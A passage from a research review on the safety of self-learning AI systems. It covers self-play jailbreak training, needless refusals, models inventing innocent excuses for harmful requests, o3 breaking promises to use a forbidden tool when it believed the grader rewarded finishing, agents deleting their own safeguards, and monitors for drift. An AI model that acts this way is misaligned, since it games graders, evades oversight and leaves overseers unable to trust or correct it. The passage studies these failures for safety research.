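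These comparisons are between successive products, which differ in much more than their exposure to GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues don't report results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so the experiment with fixed attackers is better evidence that the method works. They also say they measured needless refusals, but give no figures.

### One model in both roles

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, used a single model as both attacker and defender. Their subject was the *jailbreak*, a prompt written to make a model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. The model receives a harmful goal, writes a jailbreak for it, and then responds to that jailbreak. A separate language model scores the response from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). If the score is $s$, the rewards are

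$$r_{\text{attack}}=\frac{s-1}{4},\qquad r_{\text{defence}}=\frac{5-s}{4}$$

They always add up to 1, so one role gains exactly what the other loses.

The program also saves failures and returns to them later. It stores goals for which the attacker found no good jailbreak, and jailbreaks that the defender failed to resist. Each saved item $i$ gets a priority of

$$(1-\bar r_i)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

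where $\bar r_i$ is the model's latest reward on the item, $n_i$ is how often the program has replayed it, $N$ is the number of saved items, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. Items that the model still gets wrong come up often, and so do items it has rarely revisited. Once the model does well enough on an item, the program drops it.

The table shows averages over six published attack methods. The last column is the share of safe requests that the trained model refused on OR-Bench, a test of excessive caution. All figures are percentages.

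| Model | Attack success, no defence | After self-play without replay | After self-play with replay | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.4 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 24.6 |
| Mistral3-8B | 74.9 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 24.1 |

Self-play produced most of the improvement, and replay roughly halved the share of attacks that still succeeded on two of the models. Circuit Breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers and doesn't use self-play, let through 6.8% to 8.1% of attacks on the same models.

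The defence lowered scores in all 18 of Wang and colleagues' comparisons in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, by between 1.6 and 9.2 percentage points. The trained models refused about a quarter of the safe requests, compared with 28% to 36% under four other defences. But the paper gives no figure for the undefended models, so it's unclear how many of those refusals the training caused.

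The same model also learned to write jailbreaks, which succeeded on 59% of harmful requests to GPT-4o and 44% of those to Gemini 2.0. Anyone who releases a model trained this way might therefore also be releasing a capable attacker.

People contributed less here than they did to GPT-Red. The 5,000 harmful goals came from existing data sets, and the judge followed written rules about prohibited uses.

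### Rewarding the right refusals

Training can also reward resistance to attack without self-play. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model without an attacker, using about 6,000 prompts labelled as harmful or not and no written examples of how to respond. The model first reasons about whether the request is safe, then either answers or refuses. Software recognises a refusal by phrases such as "Sorry, I can't comply".

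The model gets a reward for refusing a harmful request and a penalty for refusing a safe one. Another model rates the answers to safe requests, and above-average answers get a bonus. The reasoning isn't scored directly, so the model has to learn what sort of reasoning leads to the right decision. It improved substantially in fewer than 200 training steps.

The next table compares results before and after training. PAIR and GCG are two published attacks. PAIR uses another language model to keep rewording a request, and GCG adds a computed string of characters to the request. The last column shows results for models trained on written refusals instead. All figures are percentages.

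| Model | Attack success, PAIR | Attack success, GCG | Safe requests refused | The same, after written refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.7 → 4.6 | 49.0 → 0.8 | 11.1 → 8.7 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.8 → 0.6 | 13.2 → 0.8 | 11.1 → 8.7 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.4 → 0.2 | 11.0 → 0.0 | 3.7 → 6.9 | 12.7 |

Needless refusals fell on two models and rose on the third. On all three, they were rarer when the model worked out its own reasoning than when it was trained on written refusals, although the models trained on written refusals had also seen more data. Circuit Breakers caused even fewer needless refusals on two of the three. Self-training improved mathematics scores on the Qwen models but lowered them by 8.3 points on Llama.

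The scoring may slightly overstate AlphaAlign's safety, because Zhang and colleagues checked the test responses for the same refusal phrases before using a second model to judge the rest. A response that apologised and then helped anyway could have counted as safe. The method also depends heavily on its labels, since someone had to decide which requests were harmful.

### Drivers that learned from copies of themselves

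In driving, robustness usually means coping with unfamiliar traffic rather than with an attacker. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues ran the largest experiment in Gigaflow, a simulator from Apple, and described it in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). One neural network controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, and learned from 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without human driving data. Training rewarded reaching a destination and penalised collisions, so safe driving was part of the aim. The program varied the strength of these rewards from one road user to the next, so some drove cautiously and others ran red lights.

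The network then beat the best specialised systems on three outside benchmarks, two of which use recorded real traffic scenes. In one of them it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and the network's fault. It also drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, but only among copies of itself that were all set to put safety first.

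AI drivers that do well among copies of themselves can do worse among other drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested drivers that had learned by self-play with a simple reward. They almost never caused a collision with these copies, but did so about ten times as often in traffic that followed a standard set of driving rules. Longer training brought no steady improvement. A more varied set of partners seems to help, as it did for GPT-Red. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), the gains from self-play held up when drivers from separate training runs met each other and when the other cars replayed human journeys.

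*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), a smaller attempt to build on Gigaflow, tested 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. That habit can be safe between copies of the same network but dangerous around human drivers, who would expect to go first on the main road. The network also learned to pass some red lights by swerving into the oncoming lane, where the simulator had no line to trigger the penalty.

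Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, compared self-play with learning from people. When driving among replayed human drivers, a network trained purely by self-play caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. A network trained mainly by imitating 52 days of human driving caused one in 1.6% of scenes, which is within the margin of error of the first figure. A network that combined self-play with just 30 minutes of human driving caused one in only 0.7%, and it also had less severe collisions and was less inclined to rush. On 200 especially difficult scenes, networks that combined self-play with human data still caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8%.

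### New attackers and new kinds of failure

KataGo learned to beat its old adversaries but then lost to new ones, which is a reason for caution about all these results. A demanding test of a defence therefore involves training a new attacker against the finished model, which none of the language model studies did.

GPT-5.6 came closest, because GPT-Red could adapt each attack to it. But GPT-Red had learned its tactics on GPT-5.5 and earlier models, while GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the defender was the last to adapt through training. The human attacks were replayed from the contest, so their writers could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues warn that models can overfit to the attacks they train on and remain vulnerable to an opponent who adapts. A much more informative test would continue training GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 and measure how much computing it needed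 before its attacks succeeded again.

The other two methods were tested only against published attacks. Some of these, including PAIR and GCG, search for a new prompt for each request, so they are harder to resist than a fixed list. But they don't learn from thousands of attempts on one model, as the adversaries in Go did. In the driving tests, the other road users were replayed humans, simple programs or copies of the driving system, and none of them was trying to cause a crash.

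Robustness carried over to similar situations. GPT-5.6 became better at resisting prompt injections in coding tasks after training on other kinds of work, and Gigaflow's network drove well on real street layouts after learning on artificial ones. There is much less evidence that robustness carries over to different kinds of failure. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injections, and the published results for GPT-5.6 cover only prompt injections. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested jailbreaks but not prompt injections. None of the three measured whether the models treated groups of people differently, so their results don't show whether the training affected bias.

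## Whether the absence of people is the cause

GPT-5.6 learned to resist attacks that no person had written, while other agents lost their caution through entirely harmless work. The absence of people therefore can't explain everything, but it could still be an important cause. The argument that it is has three premises:

1. People supply information about right answers and harm that a closed loop lacks.
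2. Without that information, errors accumulate.
3. As errors accumulate, the system becomes less safe than it would be under supervision.

If all three hold, a self-learning system should get worse when people leave the loop and better when they return.

### The argument from closed societies

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, gave the first two premises a mathematical form. They argue that a society of AI agents cannot keep improving itself, stay completely isolated and remain safe, all at once. (Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. The "Anthropic safety" in the paper's subtitle means safety by human standards and has nothing to do with the company.)

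Let $\pi^*$ be the ideal distribution of outputs by human safety standards, and $\Theta_t$ the state of all the agents after round $t$. The society is isolated if its next state depends only on its current one, with no new information about $\pi^*$. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1}) \leq I(\pi^*;\Theta_t)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much the agents' state reveals about the human standard. In the same way, a photocopy of a photocopy can't contain details that the first copy had lost. This supports the first premise, since a closed loop can't discover anything new about what people consider harmful.

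However, the inequality allows the information to stay the same forever, as it would if the agents kept their original safety rules in a file they couldn't edit. It also applies only to what the agents' state contains, and their behavior can improve without outside information. For example, majority voting can make a model more accurate.

To show that safety declines, Wang, Li and colleagues also argue that a rare kind of safe response can be missing from a round's samples, as puffins were from the bird descriptions. They then assume that when a round contains nothing similar to such a response, the response's expected probability shrinks by at least a fixed fraction, apart from a small remainder.

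Most of the conclusion depends on this assumption, which covers only the rounds with no examples. In the puffin case, gains in the other rounds offset the losses in those rounds on average. A steady decline requires something more, such as a reward that works against safe responses, or a loop that never includes a request the agents should refuse, as with the agents that learned from harmless tasks. The paper's final result is therefore that isolated systems "typically" degrade, which is weaker than the impossibility claimed in its abstract.

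The researchers also ran two small societies of agents, based on Qwen3-8B, for 20 rounds. In one, a questioner wrote problems and a solver trained on them with reinforcement learning. In the other, agents discussed topics and saved summaries in memory. The researchers tested both societies' resistance to the GCG attack on 50 harmful requests, and their truthfulness on 817 questions about health, law and other subjects. In the first society, the average harmfulness of responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and truthfulness fell. In the second, resistance to the attack declined more slowly but truthfulness fell faster.

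These results fit the theory but don't test the role of people, because no society had human supervision. The agents were also easy to attack from the start, scoring 3.6 out of 5.

The paper's remaining evidence comes from posts on Moltbook, where agents embraced an invented religion called Crustafarianism and joined a discussion about destroying human civilisation. Wang, Li and colleagues treat Moltbook as a closed society, but its posts can't show what agents do when people are absent. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone with the right access key could post as a registered agent, and a researcher found that several of the most famous screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

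Wang, Li and colleagues propose, among other remedies, an external verifier that removes unsafe material before the agents learn from it. The verifier could be a human reviewer or a set of fixed rules. So by their account, the loop needs outside information, but people don't have to supply it in every round.

### Trouble with people in the loop

When a model trains only on its own output, honest users' choices can steer it towards what those users prefer. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that also train on each other's output.

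In one experiment, two models generated images. For the first model, formulas simulated users who liked warm colours, and for the second, users who liked cool ones. Half of each model's training data was real and half was generated and curated. The researchers then added enough curated images to raise the first model's curated share to 60%. When no more than 30% of its generated data came from the second model, the added images brought the first model closer to its users' taste. In a setting where more came from the second model, they moved it further away.

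The effect can reverse even if people choose well. Suppose one model writes captions for images and another trains on those captions to make new images. One extra unit of human selection makes the captions one unit clearer but also one unit less detailed. The image model responds to the loss of detail with vaguer pictures, which make the next captions 1.5 units less clear. The net effect on clarity is $1-1.5=-0.5$. (This simplifies an example in the paper. The original gives the same total, but with its numbers, repeated training would move the models away from the balance point instead of towards it.)

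People's preferences can also change in response to the model. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, represent users' taste as a list of numbers $w$. After each round, it moves part of the way towards the average features $\bar\varphi$ of the model's new output:

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\beta)\,w_t+\beta\,\bar\varphi_{t+1}$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the more users come to like whatever the model shows them. Their choices then provide less independent information, because some of their taste came from the model. If the model trains only on generated material that these users selected, a kind of output with a large enough early advantage eventually replaces all the others.

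The researchers tested this on an image generator with ten classes, including aeroplanes and cats. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When a fixed collection of real images made up 90% of the training data, the shares of the ten classes stayed nearly equal.

This experiment is better evidence about selection than about changing taste. With $\beta$ set to 0.01, about 82% of the users' original taste remained after 20 rounds ($0.99^{20}$), so they ended up with roughly what they had wanted from the start, a model that drew almost nothing but aeroplanes. The experiment does show that people can choose in every round and still cause variety to collapse.

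Models can also become less cautious after training on data that people chose and considered harmless. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested models that had been trained on mathematics, science, puzzles or code to write out their reasoning before answering. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests. Afterwards, they did so for 60% to 95%, although nobody had tried to trick them. The threshold for harm was low (2 on a scale from 1 to 5), so the figures may include some mildly harmful answers.

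The models could still identify harmful requests, and labelled 95% to 99% of the same requests unsafe when asked to classify them. But while reasoning about an answer, they often produced a made-up innocent explanation for the request. When asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and then helped. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and it accounted for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. They searched the 1,000 training examples for one of these models, s1.1, for common phrases of this kind, such as "maybe the user", and found none.

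This partly fills a gap in the research on self-evolving agents, which never compared harmless experience that agents generated themselves with harmless material that people chose. Models can lose caution even when people choose the problems. The comparison is imperfect because some of the models learned by imitating a larger model's reasoning, so people chose the material but didn't write all of it. When Yong and Bach added just 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data, the model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability, which also suggests that the content of the data matters more than who produced it.

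People also design the graders, the automated processes that score a model's work during reinforcement learning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model learns to do what its designers want or what it believes the grader rewards. The two usually look the same, because a good grader rewards what the designers want.

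To separate them, the researchers took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and fine-tuned them on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other's swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a task that it could finish only with a forbidden tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

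The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a similar pattern in a test that pressured the model to falsify reports.

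A weakness of the method is that both sets of documents made the early version much more honest, which means they must have changed more than its beliefs about the grader. But a general increase in honesty would affect both copies, so it wouldn't easily explain why the gap between them grew.

Replacing the automated grader with a person might not help. A model can also learn what pleases a person, and high ratings misled the refund agent in much the same way. Højmark and colleagues did not compare human graders with automated ones.

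### When a proof replaces the answer key

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) replaces human answers in training with a proof checker. The model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. Other software translates the problem and the candidate into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and then searches for a proof. If it finds one, the solutions with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

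A failed search doesn't mean that the answer is wrong, since the proof may simply have been too hard to find. In that case, JURY-RL withholds credit from the majority and turns to the remaining answers. Let $\alpha$ be the majority's share of the solutions. Each solution outside the majority has a support $z_i$, the share of the *other* minority solutions that agree with it, and $\bar u$ is the average support. The rewards are

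$$r_i=\begin{cases}-c\alpha+c\alpha^2 & \text{for the majority}\\ \alpha(z_i-\bar u)+c\alpha^2 & \text{for the rest}\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is 0.01. Suppose five solutions end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. The two that say 15 each get about 0.11, the one that says 9 gets −0.20, and the five that say 12 get −0.002. The rewards add up to zero. In this example, training strengthens the runner-up and barely penalises the majority.

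The researchers trained three models on 7,500 problems. The table shows average scores, as percentages, over nine tests of mathematics, code and general ability.

| Model | Before training | Majority votes | JURY-RL | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

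JURY-RL did about as well as training on the true answers. Its accuracy also rose steadily during training, while two methods that rewarded the model's own confidence improved and then collapsed.

One comparison suggests some caution about the smaller differences. Another version of JURY-RL still rewarded the majority answer when the search for a proof failed. As Chen, Fu and colleagues describe it, this version rewards the majority whether or not there is a proof, which makes it the same as plain majority voting. They present its low average scores on the two Qwen models, 28.3% and 34.2%, as evidence of the danger of rewarding an unproven majority. But if the two methods are the same, the gaps of 4 and 7 points between them come from differences between runs or from some detail of the implementation. JURY-RL's lead over majority voting is smaller than these gaps.

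About 15% of the answers the proof checker accepted were wrong, mainly because the translation into Lean can misstate the problem. When a language model acted as the judge, 24% of the accepted answers were wrong. People still wrote the problems and built the checker, so this experiment removed only the need for people to supply right answers. For that part of their work, it is good evidence against the first premise.

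The method works only where a computer can check an answer. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) rates the best available feedback as reliable for reasoning tasks but much less so for generating images or controlling robots outside simulation. Even majority voting is impractical for robots, because there is no simple way to decide whether two sequences of movements count as the same answer.

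Fairness and good judgement have no such verifier. A program can compare a hiring model's error rates for men and women, but it needs trusted answers about who was qualified. Someone also has to decide that equal error rates, rather than, say, equal hiring rates, are the right standard. No proof can establish that a doctor's reply was tactful, or that a request for a chemical recipe came from a teacher. Another language model can give an opinion, but if it shares the first model's prejudice, the two will tend to make the same mistakes, which won't cancel out.

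### Four jobs that people do

"Supervision" covers several jobs, including choosing the goal, labelling examples, approving updates and testing the result. Jiang calls a system autonomous only if nobody intervenes in its goals, actions, feedback or updates once it has started. The experiments on self-learning systems often removed people from only some of these jobs.

The evidence is strongest that the choice of goal matters. Training loops that rewarded resistance to attack usually produced more resistant models, whereas loops that rewarded only task success often made agents less cautious. People set the goal in both cases, and they could do so once, before training began. The experiment on o3 also shows that a well-chosen goal is not enough if the model learns to follow the grader instead.

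Labelling matters less where a good verifier exists, as JURY-RL and the self-labelling image classifiers showed. For harm, which has no general verifier, a few well-chosen examples can have a large effect.

In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied agents that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it solves more tasks. The instructions began with four overlapping safeguards against using another person's login details. As long as one safeguard still works, deleting another causes almost no harm that a test could detect. The researchers deliberately proposed deleting one safeguard per round for eight rounds. With the simplest automatic check, five of six agents ended up unprotected.

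Requiring a statistically significant improvement helped, but only up to a point. Let $g$ be the true gain in task success from a deletion, $n$ the number of test tasks, and $\sigma$ the spread of the gain from task to task. With $z=g\sqrt{n}/\sigma$, the chances of accepting the deletion are roughly

$$P_{\text{simple}}\approx\Phi(z),\qquad P_{\text{significant}}\approx\Phi(z-1.645)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the deletion makes no difference to task success, $z$ is 0, so the simple check accepts it half the time and the stricter one 5% of the time. But if the safeguard slows the agent down, deleting it brings a real gain, and $z$ rises with the number of tasks. In a simulated computer operations service, the stricter check kept all six agents protected when it used 20 tasks and lost all six when it used 40. More testing gave a better measure of the benefit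 of deleting a safeguard, but no measure of the protection lost.

Adding tests for harm prevented immediate harm, but safeguards still disappeared. One agent misused login details in 2.5% of cases with its original model and in 57.5% after the researchers switched it to a weaker one. Making the safety instructions read-only preserved the safeguards, and so did checking that the agent would stay safe if any one safeguard failed. Neither remedy requires a person to approve each change.

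Stricter rules for accepting updates can also block improvements. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards halved the rate of harmful updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the rate of missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends that any change to the evaluator require approval from an authority that the update can't modify. That authority could be a person, but locked software might also work. Neither *Beyond Endpoint Performance* nor So and colleagues tested whether human reviewers would make better decisions than an automatic check.

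Testing can reveal a decline however the system learned, as long as the test is kept out of training. In the experiments for *Hyperagents* (2026), people oversaw a self-improving system whose tasks and scoring rules were fixed, and they hid the final test tasks from it. This prevented the system from training on the test, but not from exploiting flaws in its training score. Testing also helps only if someone acts on the result, as Shafayat and colleagues did when they used a few correct answers to decide when to stop training.

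No one has yet directly tested the third premise. To do so, researchers would have to run the same loop with no check, with a human check and with an automatic check, then train new attackers against each resulting system and measure its bias. None of the studies of closed societies, self-labelling or agent memory did this. There is good evidence that loops need outside information and a well-chosen goal, but no good evidence that a person has to be present while they run.

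## What monitoring can detect

A person or program monitoring a self-learning system needs a signal that changes when the system gets worse. The training loop already produces some of these signals, while others require trusted answers, new attacks or access to the inside of the network. Each signal detects only some failures.

### Reward, accuracy and variety

The reward a model gets from its own votes rises both when the model improves and when it collapses, so it is informative only alongside accuracy on a held-out test. The warning sign is the reward rising while accuracy falls.

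He and colleagues saw this gap appear in almost every setting they tried. They varied the batch size, the number of answers per problem, the randomness of the answers and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Developers training on a large set of problems should therefore expect the gap to appear eventually, and can watch for it to know when to stop.

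A larger held-out test reveals the gap sooner. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems. If a model answers each problem once and gets half of them right, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so a fall of 3 points could be noise. Using the same problems at every check and averaging several answers to each makes smaller changes visible. But the test covers only what is in the answer key, and a model's mathematics scores can rise while it refuses fewer harmful requests.

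Falling variety in a model's output is another signal that takes no extra work to collect. Entropy is the usual measure. It is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on majority votes lowered entropy faster than training on true answers. But entropy alone is a poor predictor of collapse, because some fall is normal in successful training, and the base models in the study started with higher entropy than related fine-tuned models but collapsed sooner.

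Other symptoms depend on the reward. When He and colleagues rewarded the probability of the whole answer, answers became very short, because each extra word lowers the product of the probabilities. When they rewarded low average entropy, the model repeated itself. Length and repetition are easy to track, so a developer may as well track both. But these averages hardly change when rare material disappears, so a developer who cares about a rare subject, such as puffins, has to count how often it appears. Accuracy can also fall while answers stay varied. Ding's network kept its answers balanced, but its accuracy still fell to chance.

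He and colleagues also propose a measure called the "model collapse step", which is the training step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of responses whose majority-vote reward matches the reward from a true answer key. The measure is a way to choose between models, not to warn that one is collapsing. Models that took longer to collapse went on to gain more from training on true answers. With settings that sped up collapse, seven models reached this point after 14 to 195 steps, and comparing them this way used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training them all on true answers.

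The measure would be far too late as an alarm, because nearly every reward is wrong by then. The paper's definition of reward accuracy uses true answers, although the paper describes the measure as not needing them.

### Refusals in both directions

A tester can detect a loss of caution by sending every checkpoint (a saved version of the system) the same harmful requests, along with harmless requests that resemble them. If later checkpoints refuse fewer of the harmful requests, this indicates that the system has become less cautious. The test can also detect excessive caution, which leads later checkpoints to refuse more of the harmless requests. The workplace agent had this problem when its poisoned security rule blocked authorised users.

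A system's refusal rate can stay the same even when the requests it refuses change. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, a new checkpoint answers ten that the original refused and refuses ten that the original answered. Its behaviour has changed on a fifth of the requests, but the refusal rate is the same. Chen and colleagues propose a measure called "boundary drift", which compares an agent's decisions on a fixed set of test cases with its decisions before it began learning. It shows how much the decisions differ, but not whether the new ones are better, so someone still has to review the cases that changed.

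Agents also need tests with tasks they can't complete without breaking a rule. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both how often an agent stops on impossible tasks and how often it gives up on possible ones.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured how precise behavioural tests can be. Kaplan first compared two samples of answers from the same unchanged model and, as expected, found no difference. Kaplan then fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying the harmful share from none to all. The test questions covered seeking extra resources, accepting human oversight and complying with harmful requests.

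The test reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models giving different answers each time, not from the AI judge, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge. The drift was concentrated in certain kinds of question, so a single average over all questions would have missed it.

One of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers after training on data that was 75% harmful were not visibly different from its answers after training on correct advice. A difference appeared only when 90% of the data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same trained model gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. Even replacing the reasoning with meaningless text seemed to hide some of the change. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a model could pass a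 safety test with reasoning on and then behave differently in use. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

The form of the test also matters. Kaplan cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which extra safety training made a model look well behaved in chat while it continued to misbehave as an agent. Models can also often tell when they are being tested. Kaplan found no sign that this affected the results but could not rule it out. The drift in these experiments came from harmful advice, not self-training, so they are better evidence about the test's precision than about how much drift to expect.

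### How large a test should be, and how often to run it

Suppose a model answers 1% of harmful requests when it should refuse. At every check, a tester sends 100 such requests and raises an alarm if the model fails on four or more. If the true failure rate is $p$, and each request is an independent trial, the probability of an alarm is

$$P(\text{alarm})=1-\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{100}{k}p^k(1-p)^{100-k}$$

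If the failure rate rises to 5%, the check catches it 74% of the time. If the rate stays at 1%, each check has a 1.8% chance of a false alarm. Over 20 checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-(1-0.0184)^{20}$, or about 31%.

The table shows two ways to reduce false alarms.

| Requests per check | Failures that raise the alarm | Catches a rise to 5% | False alarm per check | At least one false alarm in 20 checks |
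|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 74% | 1.8% | 31% |
| 100 | 5 | 56% | 0.3% | 7% |
| 400 | 11 | 99% | 0.3% | 5% |

Raising the threshold makes the test miss more real problems. Using more requests per check reduces both misses and false alarms, so a tester limited to 2,000 requests would often do better with five checks of 400 than with 20 checks of 100. The drawback is a longer wait between checks.

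How much the wait matters depends on how the system fails. In a slow decline, each checkpoint is only slightly worse than the last, so a tester who compares neighbouring checkpoints may never see a convincing difference. Comparing each checkpoint with the original model avoids this problem, as does pooling the results of several checks. If the failure rate has risen slowly to 3% and stayed there, one check of 100 requests catches it only 35% of the time. Pooling four such checks, with an alarm at 11 failures, catches it 66% of the time.

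Pooling is less useful for sudden changes, such as the one in the refund agent, because earlier good results dilute the bad ones. Frequent checks matter more for these changes, but each check can be small if the change is large. A test of 30 requests that raises an alarm at three or more failures would catch a jump in the failure rate from 1% to 20% about 96% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. A sensible schedule might combine a short daily test with a much larger monthly one.

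These calculations assume that the requests are independent. For each of two test sets, Kaplan wrote 30 questions in six wordings, or 180 prompts, and treated the 30 questions as the independent units. If the answers to different wordings of the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the 180 prompts would provide only as much information as about $180/(1+5\times0.5)\approx 51$ independent ones. Even if the requests are independent, a model with a true failure rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of passing all 100.

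### Differences between groups

Refusal tests are unlikely to reveal that a system serves some people worse than others. To detect that, a tester has to compare error rates between groups after each round of training, using examples that have trusted answers. The examples should come from people and stay the same throughout. Text written by the model could repeat the model's stereotypes. Data from current users could also hide a problem, because people the system serves badly may stop using it.

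This test can give an early warning, as it did in the first round of the biography experiment, but small groups make the result noisy. Suppose 90 of 1,000 nurses in a test are men, and the model correctly identifies about 80% of the nurses. The margin of error on the difference in accuracy between men and women is then about 9 percentage points. With 500 men and 500 women, it would be 5 points.

Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a tester compares men and women in 28 professions and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 76% chance of at least one. A second set of human examples can help separate real gaps from those due to chance.

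Such a test covers only the groups and decisions that its designers thought to include. It would also miss conventions that form only when agents interact. Detecting those requires testing whole groups of agents together.

### New attackers

Testing a system only against a fixed list of old attacks can miss weaknesses, as KataGo's defeats by new adversaries show. A developer can instead train a new attacker against a frozen copy of the system and measure how much computing the attacker needs to reach a given success rate. If a defence raises that amount, it has made attacks harder, even if it hasn't stopped them.

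Training a new attacker takes more resources than any other monitoring method, so a developer could reasonably do it before a major release, but not after every update. Between releases, continuing to train the previous attacker would take fewer resources, though it might keep looking for the same kind of weakness. If the attacker fails, that shows only that this training method found no successful attack within its budget. An agent with memory also needs to be tested in later sessions.

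### Reading traits inside the network

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, track a trait through the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. To find the vector for flattery, for example, researchers have the model produce flattering and non-flattering responses and record the activations for both. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the vector is the difference between the two averages. If $\bar h^+$ is the average with the trait and $\bar h^-$ the average without it, then

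$$v=\bar h^+-\bar h^-,\qquad s=\frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $s$ is the trait's score for a new set of activations $h$. A rising score means that the network's internal state is moving towards the flattering examples. According to *Nautilus Compass* (2026), Runjin Chen and colleagues used such vectors to monitor a model in use, to predict how fine-tuning would change it, and to flag training data likely to cause unwanted traits. The last use is attractive for a self-learning system because it could stop a bad batch before the model trains on it.

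Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested a similar method during training. They tracked seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, flattery and confidence. They calculated each trait's direction once, from the original model. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the network and measured how far its average activations had moved in those directions. The check took little compute because the model didn't have to write any answers.

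The monitor targets emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. The monitor was calibrated on four data sets, then tested on three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. It missed about four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged about five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). In 20 of the 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before or at the same time as the behavioural test crossed the threshold.

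The method performed well, and tracking several traits seems to matter. Two Llama runs had moved equally far along the main direction of drift, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. Only the full set of seven scores distinguished them. The method also detected changes when the answers looked normal. When Kaplan used the same code on the reasoning model, the internal scores moved steadily with the share of harmful advice.

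Three main obstacles limit the use of this monitor in a self-learning system. The tester needs access to the network's activations, which customers of a closed model don't have. The monitor also needs calibration on runs already labelled safe or dangerous, and Nghiem and colleagues warn that it may need recalibrating when the model or training method changes. In most of their experiments, they trained a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights, the distance moved levelled off within ten steps and no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed. Finally, the monitor covers only the seven traits its designers chose, which don't include unequal treatment of men and women. Nobody has tested it over many rounds of self-training.

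### Why filtering the training data is not enough

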